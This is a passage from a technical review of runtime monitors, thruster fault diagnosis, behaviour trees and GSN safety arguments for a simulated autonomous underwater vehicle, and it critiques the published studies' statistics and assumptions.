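The guarantee also covers only the average false alarm rate. A pipe follower's monitor could raise false alarms on 0.5% of straight sections and 20% of bends and still meet an overall limit of 2%, provided bends are rare enough. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact rates for each kind of input without assumptions about the data's distribution.

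### Successive frames are not independent

The most serious objection is that conformal prediction assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but successive frames from a moving vehicle don't. If the vehicle passes a rusty section of pipe that is rare in the calibration data, the monitor computes a run of small p-values, and the martingale grows as if each one were new evidence.

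Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values from their one-class monitor are not guaranteed to be independent or evenly spread between 0 and 1. They argue that frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, so the frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise and can be treated as exchangeable.

This defence is incomplete because the guarantee requires the ten frames to be exchangeable with the calibration images as well as with one another. Nearly identical frames may well be exchangeable with one another, but if the first is unusual, the other nine probably are too.

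The same problem affects the VAE monitor, whose p-values all come from one frame. If ten reconstructions of an ordinary but slightly unusual frame each get a p-value of 0.05, the martingale reaches 3,125 with *e* = 0.5. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 3,125 if the p-values were independent, but about 1 ordinary frame in 20 is this unusual. Cai and Koutsoukos saw a mild case when a speed-limit sign raised the monitor's output during an ordinary drive.

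The one false alarm with the 20-frame window also suggests that the p-values were not independent. The threshold for the martingale's logarithm was 16. If the p-values had been independent, the chance of any false alarm in 108 episodes of about 140 frames each would have been at most about 1 in 600. One false alarm is weak evidence, but correlated frames would easily explain it.

### Replies from work on dependent data

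One reply is to choose the calibration data more carefully. Kaur and colleagues took only one clip from each recorded drive so that the calibration clips were independent, which left very few clips. With 13 drives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 7%, so CODiT combines 20 p-values for each clip. They also state that a guarantee for a sequence of inputs would need an independent calibration set for every input. They considered that too slow for real-time use and reused fixed sets.

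A second reply is that dependence may do less harm than the objection suggests. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study data whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time and in which distant events are nearly independent. In terms of a monitor with *n* calibration frames, their result says that dependence can raise the false-alarm rate for the next frame by at most

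τ/(*n* + 1) + 2β(τ)

Here τ is a gap measured in frames, and β(τ) measures how much the frames before the gap still affect those after it. The bound holds for every τ, so engineers can use whichever gives the smallest total.

If the calibration set is 2,040 consecutive frames at 20 a second, and scenes more than five seconds apart are practically independent, then τ is 100, β(τ) is close to zero, and the extra false-alarm rate is at most 4.9 percentage points. A monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate could therefore have an actual rate of up to 5.9%. A calibration set ten times as long would reduce the maximum extra rate to about 0.5 points. Barber and Pananjady construct series for which the extra rate is at least about a quarter of the bound for small ε, so no general proof could lower the bound by much.

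The bound holds for a single p-value from one frame, but not for the martingale, which multiplies values from many frames. It also describes an average over many possible recordings. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study the rate that occurs in one stretch of data and show how dependence changes its uncertainty. One mission could therefore have many more false alarms than the average. The assumptions are also hard to confirm. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) observes that several leading methods for time series rely on conditions that nobody can check from finite data.

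Vanderbilt's monitors keep the calibration set fixed, which avoids a problem described in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026): a monitor that adds each new input to its comparison set gradually comes to treat a changed environment as normal. But *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows that using the same set repeatedly makes the p-values depend on one another, even when the new inputs are independent.

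With ten calibration scores, the first new score has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding them all. If three new scores in a row have done so, the chance for the fourth is 4 in 14, because the calibration set probably happened to lack high scores. Kuang and Xia calculate these changing chances exactly and build a martingale that allows for them, which restores the limit on false alarms over the whole stream. With 2,040 calibration scores and a short run, the effect is tiny. Their method still assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't solve the larger problem that successive frames are not independent.

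*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports the false-alarm rate of its martingale monitor as a measured result, valid only for the stream lengths tested, and does not claim a proven limit on that rate. It also suggests setting the alarm threshold from the highest value the monitor reaches over a full period of use.

An underwater team could apply that idea by treating each mission as one example. It would simulate 99 ordinary missions, record the highest martingale value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the largest of the 99. If the next mission is exchangeable with those, its chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however similar the frames within a mission are. But one unusual, harmless mission among the 99 could raise the threshold so high that the monitor responds late to real silt, or not at all.

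## Could the simulated BlueROV2 finish its mission with a failing thruster?

The simulated BlueROV2 could usually finish its mission with a failing thruster. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, a 2021 study, Daniel Stojcsics and four colleagues at Vanderbilt simulated 60 short missions, each with one weakened thruster. The vehicle failed to finish 27 missions when the software ignored the fault, and 6 when a neural network diagnosed the fault and the controller compensated for it. All 6 involved a badly weakened rear thruster.

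In this study the vehicle acts on the monitor's output, whereas the traffic-sign and emergency-braking studies stopped there. However, the 60 missions were routes through five waypoints, so they don't show whether the vehicle could keep following a pipe after a fault.

### A vehicle with thrusters to spare

The BlueROV2 has two vertical thrusters, which control depth and roll, and four horizontal ones mounted at 45 degrees. A person normally drives it through a cable. To make it autonomous in simulation, Stojcsics and colleagues had the mission software send a heading, a speed and a depth. At every update, an interface converts these into a temporary waypoint 50 metres ahead, and the simulator's own controller steers towards it. If the new heading differs by more than 90 degrees, the vehicle makes a three-point turn using reverse thrust.

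The vehicle's thrusters could push it sideways, but under this controller it only drives forward and turns. Two parallel horizontal thrusters and one vertical thruster would be enough for those movements, so the vehicle can lose some thrust and still steer. The ECA A9 from the 2019 pipe study has a single propeller and couldn't compensate this way.

### One tick of the behaviour tree

A behaviour tree decides what the vehicle does next. These trees came from video games, where they control characters that no player is controlling, as Serbinowska and Johnson (2022), in *BehaVerify*, explain. The program runs through the tree again at every tick, for example once a second. Each node reports success, failure or "running" to its parent, and the parent's type determines what happens next:

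- A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running.
- A selector tries its children in order and stops at the first that succeeds or is still running.
- A parallel node runs all its children.

The leaves at the bottom check a condition or carry out an action. They share data through a common memory called the blackboard.

The BlueROV2's root is a parallel node with three branches. Suppose the battery has just run low:

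1. The first branch copies the latest sensor messages to the blackboard and compares them with preset limits. It finds the battery below its limit and sets a warning flag.
2. The second branch runs the fault detector, the obstacle avoidance and the mission server, which loads one mission after another from a file.
3. The third branch is a selector called Priorities. Its children are the failsafes, in a fixed order, and the missions. It finds the battery flag set and runs the surfacing task. Because that task is still running, the selector goes no further and the mission is suspended.

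The failsafes have this order:

| Priority | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery at or below its limit | Surface |
| 2 | Sensor failure | Surface |
| 3 | Obstacle closer than the mission allows | Abandon the mission and surface |
| 4 | Battery only just sufficient to get home | Return home |
| 5 | Maximum distance from home reached | Return home |
| 6 | Pipe lost for more than 120 seconds | Circle until the pipe reappears |

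The 120 seconds allow for stretches where sand covers the pipe. A horizontal thruster fault isn't in the list, because the fault branch handles it while the mission continues.

A tree like this is small enough to check exhaustively, unlike a camera network. Serbinowska and Johnson translated a BlueROV tree from the DARPA project into a model for nuXmv, a program that examines every state a model can reach. The tree had five warnings: low battery, emergency stop, home reached, obstacle and sensor degradation. They found that only the low battery warning always triggers its own surfacing task, but every warning except home reached triggers at least one surfacing task in the same tick.

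A priority order would produce most of this pattern. If the battery and obstacle warnings arrive together, the battery task runs instead of the obstacle task, but the vehicle surfaces either way. With the fastest encoding, no check took longer than four seconds. The proofs cover only the decision logic and assume that the warnings are correct. The list of warnings differs from the 2021 failsafes, so the tree may have been a different version.

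A behaviour tree's priority order can fail without anyone noticing. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt another group's behaviour tree for a drone and found a state in which the drone didn't land even though its battery was critical. The tree used nodes with memory, which resume from the child that was running instead of restarting from the first. A low-battery event had started a navigation task, and when the battery became critical, the tree resumed that task and skipped the battery check. The drone's original specification had no property about the battery.

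The 2026 tool also accepts trees that contain neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around obstacles on a small grid. One was right on every training example and the other on 99.95% of them. Neither network steered the drone into an obstacle, but the less accurate one could leave it stuck short of its goal forever. The tool proved this by running each network on all 10,000 possible inputs. The BlueROV2's fault network has 13 inputs, so even if engineers rounded each to ten levels, the same method would need 10 trillion runs.

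### Networks for the sonar

Two more networks process the vehicle's sonar data. One labels the pixels of side-scan sonar images, which show the seabed on both sides of the vehicle, so that the software can locate the pipe. The other filters noise from the sonar that detects obstacles ahead. It is a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one reading to the next.

An assurance monitor checks the side-scan images. When the monitor's output starts to rise, the behaviour tree slows the vehicle to its minimum forward speed. If the output rises further, the tree switches off the estimate of the pipe's position. Once the output returns to normal, the tree restores the estimate and full speed.

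This lets the vehicle adjust its response to the level of uncertainty, which none of the monitors in the earlier studies allowed. Stojcsics and colleagues don't report testing it. They also don't explain how the vehicle steers while the estimate is off, or whether that time counts towards the 120 seconds after which it starts to circle.

### Diagnosing a fault from 13 numbers

Once a second, the fault network receives 13 numbers: the commands to the six thrusters, the six thruster speeds in revolutions per minute, and the commanded change of heading. It assigns each set to one of 22 classes. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 32 and 16 neurons, and about 12,700 weights in all.

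Twenty classes cover the horizontal thrusters, five for each. Each class covers a range of efficiency, the share of normal thrust that the thruster still delivers. One of the five covers efficiencies below 50%, which Stojcsics and colleagues call severe, and the other four cover the mild range from 50% to 90% in ten-point steps. Of the remaining two classes, one covers a fault in either vertical thruster and the other covers a healthy vehicle, where every thruster is at 90% or more.

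The training data came from 349 simulated runs of 300 seconds each. The team discarded the first 20 seconds of every run because the software was still starting up, which left about 97,700 sets of readings. They shuffled these and used 80% for training and 20% for calibration. The network was right on 92.6% of the calibration set.

As with the camera images in 2019, the random split probably makes this figure optimistic. Accuracy fell to 84.05% on the later test missions. Stojcsics and colleagues attribute the drop to sharper turns, which they included to make the test harder.

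Reducing every fault to a loss of efficiency also simplifies the problem, because real thrusters fail in different ways. According to *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy* (Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues, 2021), a rotor can stop turning, an object caught in the blades makes the motor draw more current, and water inside the housing can make the thruster spin faster than it should. The BlueROV2's design includes motor-current sensors, but the fault network doesn't use them.

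The team also didn't compare the network with a conventional detector. The network receives each thruster's command and resulting speed, so a simple table of the speed expected for each command might catch many of the same faults. The study therefore doesn't establish that the task needed a learned component.

### Balancing the thrust

When a thruster on one side weakens, the stronger one opposite it can turn the vehicle off course. For a mild fault, the controller therefore weakens the opposite thruster to match. For example, if a thruster falls to 63%, a correct diagnosis puts it in the 60–70% class, and the controller sets the opposite thruster to the middle of that range, 65%. This reduces the imbalance from 37 percentage points to 2, and the imbalance is at most 5 points whenever the diagnosis is correct.

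When a fault is severe, the controller switches off both the damaged thruster and its partner, leaving the vehicle with half its horizontal thrust. Stojcsics and colleagues consider it unsafe to keep running a thruster with a broken blade or a fishing net wrapped around it.

The controller makes both changes in the thruster allocation matrix, a table of numbers that relates the thrusters' forces to the vehicle's motion in each direction. Aguado and colleagues describe the usual remedy as setting the failed thruster's column to zero. They add that this requires remaining thrusters that can still control every direction the vehicle needs.

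The controller doesn't rebalance the vertical thrusters because Stojcsics and colleagues were concerned that weakening the healthy one could leave the vehicle without enough thrust to surface. Instead, the tree raises a warning, and the vehicle surfaces if the warning persists.

### Deciding whether to believe the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis could make the controller switch off two healthy thrusters, so the vehicle needs a reason to trust the network before it acts. The monitor uses conformal prediction to give each diagnosis a credibility and a confidence. An assurance evaluator combines them into one score:

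score = *a* × credibility + *b* × confidence

The evaluator accepts the diagnosis if the score is above a threshold θ and rejects it otherwise. The team chose *a* and *b* with a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of diagnoses the evaluator accepts and risk is the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong.

Suppose five diagnoses, ranked from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold admits them one at a time:

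| Diagnoses accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The average risk is about 20%. Weights that ranked both wrong diagnoses last would reduce it to 13%. The team used a grid search to find the pair of values with the lowest average risk on eight simulated sequences. An engineer then picks a point on the resulting curve based on how many errors and rejections the mission can tolerate.

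The search gave *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.3, and the team set θ at −0.1. The negative weight is strange because it makes the evaluator less likely to accept a diagnosis when confidence is higher, even though Stojcsics and colleagues describe high credibility with high confidence as the preferred situation. Their description of the method also limits both weights to between 0 and 1, which would exclude −0.3, but the results section gives the range as −1 to 1.

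Because of the odd weight, the evaluator accepts every diagnosis with a confidence below a third, whatever its credibility. For example, a diagnosis with credibility 0 and confidence 0.2 scores −0.06 and passes, although no calibration example was as unusual as this one and another class has a p-value of 0.8. The evaluator rejects a diagnosis with credibility 0.2 and confidence 1.0, which scores −0.12.

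Such cases may be rare. Low confidence could also be harmless when the competing class is the neighbouring efficiency range, since 69% and 71% need almost the same correction. Stojcsics and colleagues don't discuss the sign, and eight sequences may be too few to determine two weights reliably. An engineer would have trouble defending the current rule in a safety argument.

### What 98.37% recall counts

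Stojcsics and colleagues report that the monitor and evaluator raised recall from 84.05% to 98.37%. These two percentages measure different things. The raw network's 84.05% is the share of all its diagnoses that were right. The published percentages fit together only if 98.37% is the share of those right diagnoses that the evaluator accepted. Per 10,000 diagnoses, they imply these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
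|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,268 | 137 | 8,405 |
| Wrong | 478 | 1,117 | 1,595 |
| Total | 8,746 | 1,254 | 10,000 |

The evaluator rejected 12.54% of the diagnoses, including 70% of the wrong ones and very few of the right ones. Of the diagnoses it accepted, 94.5% were right, a clear improvement on the 84.05% for all diagnoses, although the network itself was no more accurate than before.

The 478 wrong diagnoses that passed matter more to safety. At one diagnosis a second, about four would occur in a typical 89-second mission. Many may be off by a single efficiency range, which would do little harm, but others may name the wrong thruster. The study doesn't break down the errors or give a false-alarm rate for a healthy vehicle, although reducing false positives was one of the evaluator's purposes.

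A simpler rule, accepting any diagnosis with a credibility above 0.6, may have been safer. When the team tried it, recall was 91.64% and accuracy was 92.37%, where accuracy is the share of diagnoses that were either right and accepted or wrong and rejected. If both figures are correct, the rule let through only about 60 wrong diagnoses in every 10,000, an eighth as many as the other rule, and rejected 22.4% of all diagnoses. But the paper gives a rejection rate of 29.50%, so the three figures can't all be correct.

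The team's third rule accepted a diagnosis only if the network's own output probability was above 0.99, and it rejected 81% of the diagnoses. This is a weak test of using output probability, because the team reports only that threshold and a lower one would have accepted more.

### Sixty missions

For each of the 20 horizontal-thruster faults, the team simulated three missions with rebalancing and three without. The vehicle had 150 seconds to finish, and a healthy one took about 89. Cross-track error, the vehicle's average sideways distance from its planned path, was 1.69 metres for a healthy vehicle. The table groups the faults by position and severity, and the counts for each group are derived from the averages the team published for each fault.

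| Thruster and efficiency | Missions | Unfinished without rebalancing | Unfinished with it | Cross-track error without (m) | Cross-track error with (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, 41% | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Front, 56.5–86.5% | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Rear, 41% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| Rear, 56.5–86.5% | 24 | 16 | 0 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

Rebalancing made almost no difference for mild front faults, which the vehicle could handle without it. It helped with severe front faults and mild rear ones, allowing the vehicle to finish 21 missions it would otherwise have failed. In one of these, the rear right thruster dropped to 66.5% after 50 seconds. The network diagnosed the fault in under 3 seconds, the controller set the rear left thruster to 65%, and the vehicle completed its route.

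In the six remaining failures, the vehicle ran out of time with its rear pair of thrusters switched off. Misdiagnosis was not the cause, because in both severe rear faults the network identified the right thruster and the controller responded within about two seconds. Stojcsics and colleagues observe that the BlueROV2 is more sensitive to rear faults but don't explain why.

The switch-off rule may have caused the mission failures. At 56.5% efficiency, the controller kept the weakened rear thruster running and reduced its partner, and all six missions succeeded, whereas at 41% it switched both off and all six failed. Nobody tested whether a rear pair balanced at about 41% would have reached the last waypoint. Running a damaged thruster could cause further damage, but that may be a smaller risk than leaving the vehicle unable to steer.

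Missions with severe front thruster faults took 86 to 87 seconds on average, slightly less than the healthy vehicle's missions, although Stojcsics and colleagues expect a vehicle with one thruster pair switched off to be considerably slower. The commanded speed may have needed less than half the available thrust. If so, the result might not hold against a current.

The controller took 2.42 seconds on average to rebalance the thrusters. It took about 1.6 seconds for severe faults and about 4.6 seconds for the mildest, at 86.5%, where the delay did the least harm.

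### Averages that leave out the failures

The study's average completion times understate the benefit of rebalancing because they omit the missions that the vehicle never finished. The reported average fell only from 90.55 seconds without rebalancing to 88.21 seconds with it. Counting each unfinished mission as 150 seconds changes those averages to about 117 and 94 seconds.

The reported fall in cross-track error, from 5.75 metres to 1.63, overstates the improvement. The first number covers all 20 faults, but the second leaves out the two severe rear faults, where the vehicle strayed furthest. With those included, the average error after rebalancing is 1.99 metres. That is still about a third of the original error, but it no longer matches the healthy vehicle's 1.69.

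The paper contains two errors that make it harder to follow. The text places the six unfinished missions among the runs "without FDI" (fault detection and isolation), but the table lists them among the runs with it. The final summary table also swaps the healthy vehicle's time and error with those of the fault-adaptive vehicle. Averaging the results for the individual faults confirms that 88.21 seconds and 1.63 metres belong to the fault-adaptive vehicle.

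The choice of mild faults made the test easier because their efficiencies (56.5%, 66.5%, 76.5% and 86.5%) were all within 1.5 points of the middle of their class. A thruster at 60%, on the border between two classes, would be harder to diagnose and would leave a larger imbalance after correction. Each mission also had only one fault, and the network has no class for two thrusters failing together.

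### When the vehicle doubts its own diagnosis

A more serious weakness is that the published algorithm returns the state "nominal" when the evaluator rejects a diagnosis, so the vehicle responds to an uncertain diagnosis as it would to evidence that there is no fault. Elsewhere, Stojcsics and colleagues write that the evaluator should raise an alarm when a diagnosis can't be trusted, but the algorithm has no such step.

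Leaving the thrusters unchanged after an isolated rejection is reasonable. Another diagnosis arrives a second later, and a vehicle that adjusted its thrusters on every doubtful reading would be hard to control. The rule is dangerous when rejections persist, because that is most likely to happen with faults unlike anything in the training data. For example, if a net caught two thrusters at once, the evaluator might reject every diagnosis, and the vehicle would continue as if it were healthy.

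The paper also doesn't specify whether the controller keeps or undoes a successful correction when the evaluator rejects the next diagnosis and the state returns to nominal. The missions went well enough to suggest that the controller kept the correction.

A third state, "unknown", would solve much of the problem. The vehicle could continue as normal after one rejection and slow down or surface after ten in a row. The behaviour tree already escalates this way for unfamiliar sonar images and vertical thruster faults, so the rule would probably not be difficult to add.

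### Adapting by explicit knowledge

Other researchers have approached the same problem using written knowledge instead of a learned diagnosis. In *SUAVE*, Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2023) present a testbed in which a simulated BlueROV2 searches for a pipeline and follows it. One program runs the mission, and another, the manager, decides when to reconfigure the vehicle. The first manager they tried was Metacontrol, which Aguado and colleagues had used earlier on a robot that explores flooded mines.

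The manager's knowledge includes a function called "maintain motion" and two ways of performing it, one that uses all six thrusters and one that recovers failed thrusters. When a thruster fails, the rules make the first unavailable, so the manager selects the second, and an engineer can read each of these steps.

Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, built a newer manager that can also change the vehicle's task, for example by sending it to recharge. They compared four set-ups, each over 100 missions in which a thruster failed and the water's visibility varied:

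| Manager | Time to find the pipe (s) | Pipe inspected (m) | Reaction to thruster failure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174.75 | 33.20 | – |
| Behaviour tree | 84.09 | 62.70 | 0.08 |
| Metacontrol | 89.24 | 60.57 | 1.55 |
| ROSA | 85.11 | 60.76 | 1.24 |

All three managers nearly doubled the length of pipe inspected. They also adjusted the search altitude to the visibility, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from handling the thruster.

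SUAVE's reaction times aren't comparable with Vanderbilt's 2.42 seconds, because nothing in SUAVE has to detect the fault. A program reports the failure at a preset time, and the manager only has to respond. SUAVE also assumes that a failed thruster can recover, for example by shedding debris. Vanderbilt had already built a way to change the thruster matrix when a thruster can't recover, which SUAVE's developers left to future work.

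Rezende Silva and colleagues criticise behaviour trees for mixing the logic for the robot's task with the logic for adapting when something breaks, so that changing one can force changes to the other. In their tests, the behaviour tree performed as well as ROSA and reacted faster, so the argument for ROSA is that it is easier to reuse. Vanderbilt's tree avoids some of the mixing by keeping fault handling in a separate branch, but its failsafes and missions sit under the same selector.

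ROSA has no general fault detector, so users have to supply one for each application. Vanderbilt's network could serve as one by reporting each thruster's estimated efficiency as a measurement. If it also reported the evaluator's rejection rate, an engineer could write a readable rule that suspends the inspection when a high rejection rate has left the vehicle's condition uncertain for too long.

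## How was the safety argument built, and what did it rest on?

Vanderbilt's engineers built a safety argument by drawing claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and linking them to the models, test results and proofs that the toolchain stored. The pipe follower's argument had about 100 blocks. A later method was designed to draw such diagrams automatically, but a person still had to judge whether each test result was good enough for the claim it supported.

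### Claims with files attached

In a GSN diagram on paper, an evidence node names a document, and the reviewer has to find it. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *ACCESS*, their paper on developing safety-critical systems around assurance cases, that the notation has no built-in way to trace a node to an outside file or model.

According to Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, the ALC toolchain allowed any node in the safety argument to contain links to architecture models, test results or formal verification results. Links from evidence nodes led to the evidence itself, while other links showed which component a claim concerned or why the author had split a claim in a particular way.

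If an evidence node links to a test run of the pipe follower, a reviewer can use the toolchain's stored metadata to trace a claim about safe steering back to the network's training images.

### One branch of the pipe follower's argument

The safety argument requires the vehicle to never hit the pipe, to keep it in view and to maintain a minimum speed. These goals can conflict, since a vehicle that stays far from the pipe is less likely to hit it but more likely to lose sight of it. Testing each goal separately would be misleading, so the same runs have to meet all of them.

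Hartsell and colleagues give the number of blocks in the full argument but print none of them. The smaller diagram they published elsewhere contains enough to reconstruct one branch. The last column of the table below lists what each step needs to work.

| Step | Content | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The vehicle avoids collision with the pipe at all times | A stated range of water, seabed and current |
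| Supporting claim | The planning network puts out a safe heading | A definition of "safe", and a reason to think that safe headings produce a safe path |
| Evidence | Statistical analysis of system tests | Enough runs in the stated conditions, and a pass mark set in advance |
| Linked files | The test run and its metadata | Proof that the vehicle carries the network that the team tested |

The toolchain's hashes could meet the last need. For the evidence step, the case study reports a heading error of under half a degree on one new pipe, but it gives no pass mark and doesn't define a safe heading. Some of the other blocks may have covered the controller, the seabed and the definition of safety, but readers can't check.

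Hartsell and colleagues write that test data alone are generally insufficient for a safety-critical system. The toolchain had some early support for adding proofs, but they report no proof about the pipe-following network.

An example from Alif, who worked on GSN arguments for a pipe-following vehicle, shows why the steps between evidence and claim matter. A system has three sensors and a circuit that picks the middle reading. The argument for its reliability is that one faulty sensor can't spoil the result, and that two or three sensors are very unlikely to fail in the same way. Testing each sensor separately can't support the second reason. Three cameras in the same cloud of silt will all fail together, even if each passed its own test.

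### Generating the diagram

Ramakrishna and colleagues wanted to replace most of the drawing with a search. Their method starts from three inputs:

- a certification criterion, such as "the car keeps a safe distance", written in ordinary language
- graphs of the design that show which functions depend on which components
- an evidence store, which is a table with one row per claim, listing the type of evidence, the component and the assumptions under which the evidence holds

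The method has no separate step for choosing an argument pattern. The shape of the argument comes from the design graphs, as follows:

1. An expert rewrites the criterion by hand as a structured claim, which becomes the top goal.
2. In the Seal step, the tool searches the evidence store for a result that directly supports the goal. If it finds one, the branch is finished. If it finds several with compatible assumptions, it takes the one with the highest confidence score.
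3. If it finds none, the Expand step uses the design graphs to identify what the goal's function depends on. It creates a smaller goal for each dependency and joins them with AND or OR.
4. The Link step saves finished branches so that the tool can reuse them wherever the same goal appears again.
5. The tool repeats these steps until every branch ends in evidence. If a goal has no evidence and no further parts, the tool marks it as orphaned and stops, because nobody can argue the top claim until new evidence exists.
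6. Finally, an evaluation combines the confidence scores from the bottom of the diagram to the top.

The method's most useful feature for a reviewer is that it marks orphaned goals, which are claims with nothing under them. An author can easily overlook one in a hand-drawn diagram of 100 blocks.

The tool could assemble an argument quickly, but only after people had decided which component each piece of evidence concerned, whether that evidence was sufficient, and what assumptions it depended on.

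### The remote-control car

The demonstration used DeepNNCar, a remote-control car with a camera and a laser scanner, and did not involve the underwater vehicle. Two of these cars drive around an indoor track, and the rear car has to brake automatically before it gets too close to the one in front. The demonstration's evidence store had 14 rows, all based on hardware or software tests.

No evidence directly supported the top goal, so the method split it into three subgoals: the car detects the obstacle, measures the distance to it, and sends the right braking command. After six rounds, every branch of the argument ended in evidence.

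The branch for detecting the obstacle has a serious gap, although the result looks complete. A neural network detects the obstacle from camera images. Because the design graph shows that detection depends on the camera, the tool moved down to the camera and closed the branch with the camera's test results. Those results don't show that the network can recognise a car, so the finished argument has no direct evidence for the learned component, which was the reason for developing the toolchain.

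The evidence store had a row for the detection network that included software tests, although the worked example treats the goal for that network as having no evidence. One of the row's assumptions is that the network's weights are correct. A hash can confirm this if it means only that the car has loaded the right file, but if it means that the network has learned its task, the argument is circular.

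The braking branch has a similar gap. A car going too fast to stop can detect an obstacle, measure its distance, send the correct command and still hit it. None of the 14 rows contains a measured stopping distance. A dependency graph lists the parts that have to work, but the car's safety also depends on how quickly they work together.

The first step, which was done by hand, also contains an error. The text requires the measured distance to stay above the minimum, but the formula requires it to be below. This is probably a misprint, but a tool that applied the formula as written would collect evidence that the cars were too close.

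In 2020 the software wasn't yet fully functional for online validation, according to Ramakrishna and colleagues, and an expert still did the evaluation by hand. They conclude that the method significantly reduces time and human effort but give no measurements.

### Patterns for whole arguments

Vanderbilt's later work used argument patterns, which are pieces of GSN with blanks to fill in. A simple pattern might be "hazard ___ has been reduced to an acceptable level because component ___ meets requirement ___". Given a list of hazards and a model linking them to components, a program can fill in the pattern once for each hazard.

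Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues presented this approach in *Automated Method for Assurance Case Construction from System Design Models* (2021). Hartsell's dissertation from the same year, *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, describes it as filling in argument patterns with information from existing design models and combining the patterns into a full argument.

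Patterns could fill the gap in the car's argument. A pattern for neural networks might always require evidence about training data, test performance and the runtime monitor, so a program couldn't complete that branch with camera tests alone. But someone has to choose the right pattern for each part of the argument.

Ramakrishna, Jin and colleagues worked on automating the choice of assurance case patterns in *Automating Pattern Selection for Assurance Case Development for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). Their example was a road vehicle in the CARLA driving simulator. The project's repository, *AV Assurance*, contains the simulation set-up, sample patterns and sample assurance reports. It lists the tool, ACCELERATE, as still under development.

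A good pattern ensures that the argument has a place for each kind of evidence, but not that the evidence an engineer supplies is good.

### When is a test result enough?

In both the hand-drawn and the generated arguments, a link from a claim to a test result doesn't show that the result supports the claim. Automation can make this problem worse. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a warning by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. She argues that they should try to show how the system could become unsafe. The Seal step instead searches a store of supporting evidence and, when there is a choice, keeps the result with the highest confidence. If one test of a sensor went well and another went badly, the finished diagram could include only the good result.

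The project's approach was partly to express confidence as a number. Karsai's *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists formalising the safety argument, so that it can be evaluated dynamically, among the project's wider aims. Numbers fitted this aim because a computer can recalculate a number during a mission far more easily than it can reconsider a written argument.

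For the car's laser scanner, an expert scored several attributes between 0 and 1. Measurement precision scored 0.8 at up to 3 metres and 0.5 at 6 to 12 metres. Software scored 0.8 if written in C++ and 0.5 if written in Python. The expert also scored the developers' knowledge of motors and communication protocols, then chose weights by intuition. A formula based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence, was meant to turn the scores into one number.

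Above the evidence, the rules are simple. AND passes up the lowest score and OR passes up the highest. Both can give strange results:

- The car's argument has one branch for a stationary leader and one for a moving leader, joined by OR. If the first scored 0.9 and the second 0.3, the top claim would score 0.9. Yet the text requires sufficient evidence for both situations, which calls for AND and a score of 0.3.
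- If ten claims joined by AND each score 0.9, the claim above them also scores 0.9. If the scores were probabilities and the claims were independent, the chance that all ten are true would be only 35%.

Ramakrishna and colleagues don't define the scores as probabilities, so the second result isn't an arithmetic error. But this leaves unclear what a score of 0.9 means and how high a vehicle's score should be before launch.

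In a 2019 case study, Hartsell and colleagues accepted that proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments had been criticised and needed further refinement, citing a 2017 investigation of such methods by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. The 2020 paper shares four authors with that case study and introduces its own confidence score, but it doesn't cite the criticism.

### Ways to meet the objection

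Ramakrishna and colleagues concede that GSN doesn't show whether evidence is sufficient, and that a confidence score is probably not enough either. They describe a proposal by Richard Hawkins and colleagues to write a safety argument, which contains the claims and evidence, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why the evidence is good enough.

For the pipe follower, the safety argument would use test statistics to support the claim about safe headings. The confidence argument would have to explain why the test runs represent the real site and why the simulated images resemble real ones. Stating these reasons lets a reviewer challenge them, though it doesn't strengthen weak evidence. In 2020, the Vanderbilt team was working on adding a node for such reasons. *Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases* describes another group's framework for generating assurance cases with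 both argument patterns and confidence patterns, and presents case studies from aerospace.

A program can also compare the assumptions behind the evidence with those behind the goal, a check Ramakrishna and colleagues call evidence coverage. The evidence shouldn't assume anything that the goal doesn't. In the car's evidence store, the camera's results assume more than 100 lumens of light, so they can't support a goal that also covers darker rooms. The same check would reject clear-water tests as evidence for a vehicle that has to work in silt.

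Using automation to check assumptions is better than using it to produce a single score, because a failed check identifies the specific problem. But the program can only compare assumptions that someone has written down. If nobody recorded that all the test pipes were the same colour, it can't detect that a rusty pipe falls outside the tests.

Confidence scores are easier to defend when engineers use them only to choose between two pieces of evidence, because the scores then have to be in the right order but not exact. The car was a limited test of this use because most claims in its safety argument had only one piece of evidence.

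### Underwater arguments that a computer checks

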